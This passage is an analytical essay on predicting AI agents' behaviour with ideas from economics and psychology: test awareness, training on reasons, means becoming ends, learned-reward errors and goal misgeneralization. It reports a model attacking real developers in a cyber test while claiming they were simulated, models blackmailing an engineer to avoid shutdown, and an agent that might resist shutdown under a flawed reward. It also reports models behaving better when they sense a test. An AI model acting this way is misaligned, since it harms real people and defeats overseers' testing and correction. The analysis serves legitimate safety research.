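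Another possible explanation is that the model did not believe what it was told. Suppose it attacks only if it puts the chance that the target is real below 20%, and it starts at 5%. If, say, a third of simulated tests include such a statement, then the statement raises the chance to only 14%, and the model still attacks. The reasoning that Järviniemi and colleagues read gives this some support, because the model frequently concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. But its justifications were invalid. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in one run the model reasoned that the code-sharing site GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet apparently still treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

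The invalid justifications suggest that the model's inclination to attack may have produced its reasoning, rather than the reverse. In that case its stated belief is a poor guide to its behaviour, as it was for the investors whose holdings barely followed their forecasts. Alternatively, the model may have understood that it would harm someone but given this little weight compared with finishing the task. Its goal would then be at fault, and neither more facts nor more careful planning would help.

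Researchers could narrow this down by asking the model whether the target is real immediately before it acts, in the same session. If it answered yes and then stopped, it had the information but hadn't been using it. If it answered yes and attacked anyway, disbelief would be an unlikely explanation, and the researchers could then vary how much the task mattered. Asking the question might itself change the model's behaviour, which would also be worth knowing.

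Anthropic has described four earlier incidents in which beliefs played a larger part. Its models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the open internet. The models were too slow to give up this false belief, and tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems they had reached were real. These events also seem rare. An automated search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, which found no other case as severe.

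### The Lucas critique applied to AI tests

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays but more often remarked that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks.

Suppose a model attacks in 2% of cases when it thinks it is in a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it recognizes 90% of tests, researchers will measure an attack rate of 3.8%. If it mistakes only 10% of real situations for tests, its attack rate in real use will be 18.2%. A forecast based on the researchers' accurate test data would be too low by a factor of almost five. As in Lucas's argument, the model's behaviour depends on what it expects, and moving from testing to real use changes its expectations.

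Past behaviour could also make an agent look worse than it would be under new conditions. Mythos 5 seems to have used the idea that its targets were simulated as a reason to attack, so it might behave better without that excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, since telling the model the truth didn't change what it did.

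### Training on cases and training on reasons

If a model's weights contain a rule that works badly in new situations, the developer can retrain the model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this at Anthropic. They mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, in fictional scenarios where an AI agent has a strong goal and finds an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Before retraining, the model behaved badly in 22% of these tests.

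Researchers first trained the AI on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, in which it did not take the unethical option. This reduced the rate of unethical choices only to 15%. They then generated new answers to the same kind of scenario in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data.

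Kutasov and colleagues found that their most efficient training data looked quite unlike the tests. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice matched the improvement from 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit.

| Training data | Tokens | Bad behaviour in the tests |
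|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training a model directly on a test makes the test less useful for predicting how the model will behave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies of tests for blackmail, almost never resorted to blackmail in those tests. In situations far from its training, though, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training.

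Perhaps examples of good behaviour teach the model what to do in one kind of situation, while reasons let it work out what to do in others. With reasons, the model would be able to re-optimize instead of relying on a stored answer. But the evidence doesn't establish that the model uses the reasons in this way. In the final step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of the model's intended character. Without this step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, but the rewriting probably improved many features of the answers besides their reasoning.

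The training may also have strengthened a character that the model plays. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the intended character and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well. A model with a firmer character would behave better in many new situations without reasoning better about them.

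The experiments also don't show how such a model responds when its incentives change. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments reward cheating. They didn't test whether a model that has learned good reasons is quicker to drop an outdated method, such as a tool that no longer works. This seems plausible, since someone who knows why they use a tool can tell when the reason no longer applies.

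### What a forecaster has to measure

Past behaviour can't identify an agent's goal if several goals would have produced the same behaviour. An agent that wants to deliver parcels and one that wants to visit the depot make the same trips while the depot is open. To tell them apart, a forecaster has to find conditions where the two goals lead to different actions, and then make sure that the agent has the relevant facts and replans. Otherwise an old belief or habit could be mistaken for an unusual goal. This matters most for trained agents, which may have learned a goal their developers didn't intend.

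A forecaster can map an agent's decision rule by varying its situation within familiar limits and recording what it does. Finding out what makes the agent rethink is harder. The forecaster has to vary the stakes, the novelty of the situation and the frequency of change one at a time, and record how often the agent checks its facts, how long it reasons and whether it changes its action.

An experiment could give an agent a saved note that one supplier is the cheapest, change the prices without telling it, and vary the order size from $10 to $1,000. By the formula for checks, the agent should check the note ten times as often for $1,000 orders as for $10 orders. The experimenter could also describe a $10 order as critical and a $1,000 order as routine, to test whether the agent responds to the money or only to the wording.

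A test for sunk costs would compare two agents with the same half-finished project when a better approach becomes available. One has done the work itself, and the other has received it with a full record of it. The remaining work and the likely benefit are the same for both. If the agent that did the work abandons it less often, its past effort is affecting its choice. Without the full record, the first agent would know more about the project and might have good reason to continue, so the result would be ambiguous.

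Such experiments are much easier with AI agents than with people. A researcher can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point and change one fact, as AISI did in its replays, but nobody can put the same household through a reform twice. However, copies of a model share its faults. Households rethink their mortgages at different times, so their average behaviour changes gradually. If one copy of a model doesn't notice that a tool has become unreliable, most of the others probably won't either. Their behaviour may stay predictable for months and then change all at once when the developer releases a new version.

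A forecaster who can measure only one thing should probably measure what makes the agent rethink. An agent that seldom rethinks will keep following its old rule, even if the rule now does harm, so its past behaviour is a good guide to what it will do. Past behaviour is much less useful for an agent that rethinks whenever conditions change, and the forecaster needs to know that agent's goals and what information it has.

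## Can a means come to be valued as an end?

Rethinking can correct a decision rule but not a goal, so an agent that has come to want an old means for its own sake can still choose it after careful planning. Economists have a reason for rarely including this possibility in their models.

### Why economists hold tastes fixed

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. Most people take the title, a Latin proverb about not arguing over tastes, to mean that a discussion has to stop once it comes down to a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker instead compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they will still be there next year.

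Their rule requires economists to explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes or knowledge, which they can check against other data. A change in taste could account for any behaviour, so saying that smoking fell because people now like cigarettes less explains very little. Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove their thesis directly, and asked economists to judge it by how useful its explanations were.

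In Stigler and Becker's theory, a household combines the things it buys with time and skill to produce what it wants, such as health or the enjoyment of music. Everything it buys is therefore a means. If a woman listens to more music every year, Stigler and Becker would say that listening has built up her skill, which they call consumption capital, whereas the usual explanation is that her taste for music has grown. If an hour of music now gives her twice as much enjoyment as it used to, each unit of enjoyment takes half the time, and she may well choose to listen more. With heroin, by contrast, past use reduces the euphoria from a given dose, so a user who is unwilling to give up much euphoria takes more and more of the drug.

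They explain habit as a way of saving effort. Suppose a shopper searches for the cheapest seller of some item, then keeps buying from that seller for a while. If a search costs C, the item costs p, and the seller's price rises by a fraction δ with each purchase, the best number of purchases between searches is

r = √(2C/(δp))

Suppose a shopper buys a $10 item, its price rises 1% with each purchase, and a search takes $5 worth of effort. The shopper should search again after ten purchases. The formula has the same form as the one for how often an AI agent should check a saved note. The shopper is loyal to the seller only to avoid searching, and would stop being loyal at once if searching became free.

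### Addiction with an unchanging utility function

Addiction looks like the clearest case of a changing taste, but Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, modelled it with a utility function that never changes. A person's utility at any moment depends on c, their current consumption of the addictive good, on y, their consumption of everything else, and on S, a stock that represents past consumption of the addictive good. In a simple version, the stock changes each year by

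c − δS

where δ is the share that wears off. A larger stock can make another unit of the good more attractive. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if consuming more now would lead them to consume more later. This is likelier for people who care little about the future, because the harm from a larger stock comes later.

Suppose 40% of the stock S wears off each year, and a person's best plan is to consume 0.6S − 2 units a year, or nothing if that is negative. With a stock of 10, the person consumes 4 units, which exactly replaces what wears off. Someone who starts with a stock of 11 consumes 4.6 units, so the stock grows, and after ten years they consume 7.7 units a year. Someone who starts with 9 consumes 3.4 units, which is too little to maintain the stock, and after ten years they consume only 0.3 units a year. An observer might conclude that only the person who started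 with 11 had learned to love the good, though both have the same utility function and differ only in their history.

The theory also predicts that people will smoke less as soon as they learn that cigarette prices will rise, because smoking now increases the desire to smoke later. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* finds that earlier evidence for this was fragile. It then tests the prediction using US state taxes that legislators had passed but that had not yet taken effect, and finds that consumption fell in advance. This is good evidence that smokers look ahead, but it doesn't show that their tastes are fixed, because a smoker who expected to like cigarettes more and more might also cut down before a price rise.

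If utility is fixed, an agent that pays attention and works out its best plan will drop a useless means. A household in the Danish mortgage study kept its old loan because it wasn't paying attention or because refinancing was unpleasant, and the model includes no attachment to the loan itself. A delivery agent that values only delivered parcels will stop visiting a closed depot once it notices the closure and replans, however many times it has been there.

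An economist can avoid this conclusion by supposing that the agent always wanted the enjoyment of visiting depots and has gradually become better at producing it. Fixed utility is then consistent even with an agent that loves depots. Stigler and Becker's rule is a constraint only if economists decide in advance what people can want. It is therefore more useful to ask whether an agent gives up a means when it knows that the means no longer serves its original purpose.

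### Motives that outlive their origins

The psychologist Gordon Allport thought that people often come to value a means as an end. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argued against theories that trace every adult motive back to a few basic instincts. In one of his examples, a sailor first goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. In another, a good workman can't bring himself to do a careless job, even when high standards lose him money. Allport called such motives functionally autonomous, meaning that they grew out of earlier motives but no longer depend on them.

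Habits or stored action values could explain some of his evidence more simply. Rats that had learned a long path to a goal kept using it for a time after they had also learned a short one, and rats trained while hungry often repeated what they had learned when they were full. Neither result requires that the rats wanted to run for its own sake. In another experiment, an irritating substance was put on rats' ears twice, four days apart. A month after the experiment began, their ears had healed but they were still scratching more than usual, which could also be a habit.

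The sailor is harder to explain as a case of habit, because a habit usually needs a familiar setting to trigger it and he is far from the sea. To satisfy his longing, he would have to make new plans, such as buying a boat, and spend money, which he once went to sea to earn. But he may have enjoyed the sea from the beginning, in which case it was never only a means. Allport's everyday examples can't rule this out, because nobody measured what the people in them wanted before they started.

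Allport accepted one serious objection from the psychologist William McDougall. If practice turned means into ends, people should be most attached to what they have practised most, yet people usually walk or get dressed only for some other purpose. Allport answered that a skill motivates people only while they are still mastering it. Learner drivers want to drive, but once driving is automatic it becomes a way of getting somewhere. Interests such as art and science last because nobody ever fully masters them.

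If Allport was right, a routine trip to a depot is unlikely to become an end, while an open-ended pursuit such as saving money is more likely to. Long practice strengthens a rat's habits, making it less sensitive to the value of its food, but according to Allport it also removes interest in the activity.

Economists have also questioned whether tastes are fixed. In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), Bowles argued that markets, firms and other institutions influence what people want as well as what they can get. He cites experiments from the 1960s by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke, who gave people different kinds of tasks and then measured their attitudes. In under four hours, the tasks had changed people's views about how to organize groups, and also about family life and society, topics nobody had mentioned. Bowles also describes how a worker who becomes a foreman soon adopts the opinions of other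 foremen, perhaps because people find it uncomfortable to act against their own values. He conceded that most of the effects he described lacked evidence that would convince a determined sceptic.

He also suggested how to recognize a real change in preferences. If an institution changes only people's incentives, their behaviour should change back when they leave it, but if it has changed their preferences, they will keep those preferences in new situations. This test is useful but not conclusive, because habits can also spread to situations that resemble the old one.

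### Goals picked by habit

Habit and planning can also work together. In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris argue that people may choose a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. This saves effort, because there are too many possible goals to consider them all.

A delivery agent that picks its goals by their stored values might have a high one for "get to the depot". If a bridge closes, the agent finds another route, and if its van breaks down, it rents another. This persistence may only come from an out-of-date stored value, even though an observer would probably conclude that the agent badly wants to be at the depot. If the value is out of date, enough wasted trips will make the agent pick a different goal.

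An agent that finds ingenious new ways to reach a goal doesn't necessarily value that goal as an end. It may change its methods without having reconsidered the goal itself. Ordinary replanning won't correct this mistake, because it starts from a goal that the agent chose by habit.

### Agents without a record of their goal

The agents in economic models can always recompute their decision rule, because the model keeps their utility function separate from it. A trained agent may have no separate record of its utility function. A Q-learning program, for example, stores an estimate of what each action is worth but not the reasons for that estimate.

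If the developer switches off learning after training, the stored value of the depot never falls, no matter how many wasted trips the agent makes. In familiar situations, the agent will behave exactly like one that values the depot for its own sake. It may make little sense to ask whether the agent values the depot as a means or as an end, because the program contains nothing else that the depot could be valued as a means to.

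Training can also reward means and ends alike. Policy-gradient methods make all the actions in a successful attempt more likely, including those that were only steps toward the goal. If every successful delivery in training went through the depot, the training gave the agent no reason to prefer delivering parcels over visiting the depot.

Some people expect capable agents to avoid valuing a means as an end. An agent that pursues something because of a belief can stop when the belief changes, as people often do. Many people work for decades at jobs they never come to love, so a means doesn't become an end just because someone relies on it for a long time. A language model can also reason about its purpose in words, even if its weights contain no separate record of a goal.

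Training may also help. *What goals will AIs have?* describes the argument that an agent pursuing anything other than reward will sometimes score lower because of it, and that training will then correct it. One counterargument it gives is that these situations may be very rare. If the goals of visiting the depot and delivering parcels call for different actions in only one training task in 10,000, the other 9,999 give the agent no reason to prefer one goal to the other.

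Greater capability helps only if the agent still has its original goal. If that goal is to deliver parcels, a more capable agent will notice sooner that the depot has closed. But if the agent has come to want to visit the depot for its own sake, greater capability will make it better at getting there, and the agent has no reason to want a different goal.

### When the reward pays for the means

A means can also become an end because the developer's reward function, rather than the agent's own stored values, treats it as one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much damage this can do when a program learns rewards from human choices.

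One example is a person called Alice who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. An assistant trying to help her should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. The assistant can't tell from her choice alone which it should do.

Their main example has three states. An agent normally sits in a waiting state, where its reward is 0. At each step it can try to leave, and it succeeds with a probability of 1 in 15. It then reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a reward of 20 and sends it back to the waiting state. The intended policy is always to move on. One round takes an average of 15 steps of waiting and two more to pass through the other states. Its total reward is 20 − 1 = 19, which is 19/17,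 or about 1.12, per step.

Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it pays x in the intermediate state. Staying there earns x at every step, while a full round earns (20 + x)/17 per step. Staying looks better if

x > (20 + x)/17

which is true when x is above 1.25. A mistake of little more than 2 points, in a world with a prize of 20, makes the agent sit in the intermediate state for ever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result.

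Learned rewards contain this kind of mistake because people judge a situation partly by what it will lead to. The value of a state can be measured as the extra total reward an agent following the best policy would earn by starting there instead of in the waiting state. From the intermediate state, the agent earns 19 in two steps. From the waiting state, it would earn about 2.2 on average over the same two steps, so the difference is 16.8.

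| State | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

The intermediate state and the goal have very different rewards but almost the same value. Someone who compares two short clips of the agent's behaviour will prefer one that ends in the intermediate state to one that ends in the waiting state, because the prize follows the intermediate state. A common method of learning rewards assumes that people compare only the rewards within the clips, so it attributes this preference to a high reward in the intermediate state. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this way between single steps, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. An agent trained with the values in the table as its rewards would earn 16.8 per step by staying in the intermediate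 state and 2.1 by completing rounds.

The learned reward can be much closer to the true reward and still keep the agent in the intermediate state. In this example, a blend of 13% value and 87% true reward is enough. Only 1.2% value is enough if the prize is 200 and the chance of leaving the waiting state is 1 in 150.

An agent can store the same 16.8 as a value without this problem. A Q-learning program in the intermediate state compares staying with moving on, and moving on has the higher value because staying incurs a penalty of 1 and only delays the prize. The problem arises when a program uses a value as if it were a reward, because the stored value counts the prize once, but a reward of 16.8 is added again at every step.

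Learning rewards from choices can also turn a person's outdated belief into an agent's goal. If people compare clips of the agent's behavior while the depot is open, the learned reward function may reward the agent for arriving there, and it will keep doing so after the depot closes. Telling the agent about the closure won't stop the visits, because they still increase the reward it has learned to maximize. The outdated valuation is in the reward function, so the developer has to correct it there.

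### How far the example applies

This failure is likely under two conditions. The agent can't return often to the states with the highest reward, and it can stay in, or return as often as it likes to, a state with low reward but high value. Marklund and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which an AI therapist treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder. The treatment includes having patients resist their compulsions for a short time, then for longer. If the learned reward function rewards each short success, and cured patients stop coming, the therapist gets the most reward by never moving on to the longer exercises. Another case is an agent whose developers want it to shut down. If the learned reward function rewards steps towards shutting down, the agent may stay on so that it can keep taking them.

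Marklund and colleagues proved their main results only for the three-state example, and they think that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. But something similar has happened in practice. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent received the learned reward for reaching the top rung and stayed there indefinitely.

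Rewards that developers write by hand can have the same fault. In the 1990s Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal, and rewarded it for getting closer. It learned to circle the goal without arriving. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues described a way to reward progress without changing which policy is best. In outline, the program gains reward for moving closer and loses it again when it moves away, so riding in circles earns nothing.

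That solution requires someone to separate progress from the goal, which a reward learned from choices fails to do. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a method that tries to learn the two separately. It assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards within it plus the value of the state where it ends. Suppose two clips end in the intermediate state, but in one the agent has waited there for five extra steps. A person who understands the task will prefer the shorter clip, since waiting reduced the total reward by 5 and gained nothing. That choice shows that the state has a low reward, even though its value is high. The method therefore needs comparisons between clips of different lengths, and it still depends on people judging correctly what a situation will lead to.

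### Agents that pursued a proxy

An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. *What goals will AIs have?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small neural network to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network walked past it and went to the top right. It had apparently learned to go to that corner first and look for the cheese only once it was there.

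In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published experiments on a problem they called goal misgeneralization. One of them especially resembles a means becoming an end. An agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but the test had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use, and sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the on-screen pictures of the keys it already had.

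These agents were small networks that chose their moves directly, and nobody could tell them that conditions had changed or ask them to reconsider. The second agent's training had also never given it a reason to leave a key behind, so the results don't show whether it wanted keys for their own sake or was following a rule that had worked well when keys were scarce.

Researchers can give a language model the information it is missing. In Ye's 2026 test of tool use, DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped using its failing tools when Ye told it to switch, so it probably was not attached to the tools themselves. Mythos 5 kept attacking after AISI's researchers told it that the target was real. Its behavior is harder to classify, because disbelief, a habit from training or a changed goal could each explain it.

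### Telling an old estimate from a new goal

Psychologists can tell habits from plans by making a reward less appealing, as in the experiments with rats and levers, or by breaking the connection between an action and its result. According to *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing*, rats with long training seem insensitive to both changes. But an animal that keeps responding may have a strong habit, poor planning or a new liking for the activity. Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018), in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, point out that mistakes in a common test of habits could come from either strong habits or weak planning, and they used brain scans to investigate.

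Researchers can intervene more directly with an AI agent. Suppose an agent keeps driving to a closed depot. The table shows what it should do after each of three successive steps, depending on what is wrong.

| Step | Outdated belief | Outdated rule | Goal picked by habit | Depot valued as an end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell it that the depot has closed | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
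| Have it plan its actions afresh | – | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Have it reconsider why it is going | – | – | Stops | Continues |

An agent could continue through all three steps without valuing the depot as an end, because it didn't believe the news or because it reconsidered badly. To check its belief, researchers could reward it for accurately predicting how many parcels it will collect at the depot. They could check its reasoning by giving it a similar problem about a place it has never visited.

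A better test is to make the agent choose between the means and the end. Researchers could offer it a choice between delivering ten parcels without visiting the depot and delivering nine with a visit. An agent that values the depot only as a means should always take the ten. If it chooses the nine, the researchers can lower that number until it switches. An agent that would accept seven parcels but not six is giving up three parcels for a visit. An agent that valued only depot visits would choose the visit even if it delivered no parcels.

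The offers should look unlike anything in the agent's training, so that the agent can't choose by habit. Researchers could also test whether the agent will do something new for the depot's sake, such as spending money to keep it open when all the parcels go elsewhere. To rule out a general preference for familiar places, they should repeat the test with a building that the agent has visited equally often but that never had any parcels.

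Further training is a poor way to tell an outdated estimate from a changed goal. If developers stop rewarding visits, the visits will probably become rarer in either case, because training can alter both. An agent that understands it is in training might also stop visiting only until the training ends. The test is more informative with fixed weights, where researchers can give each copy of the agent different facts and compare what the copies are willing to give up.
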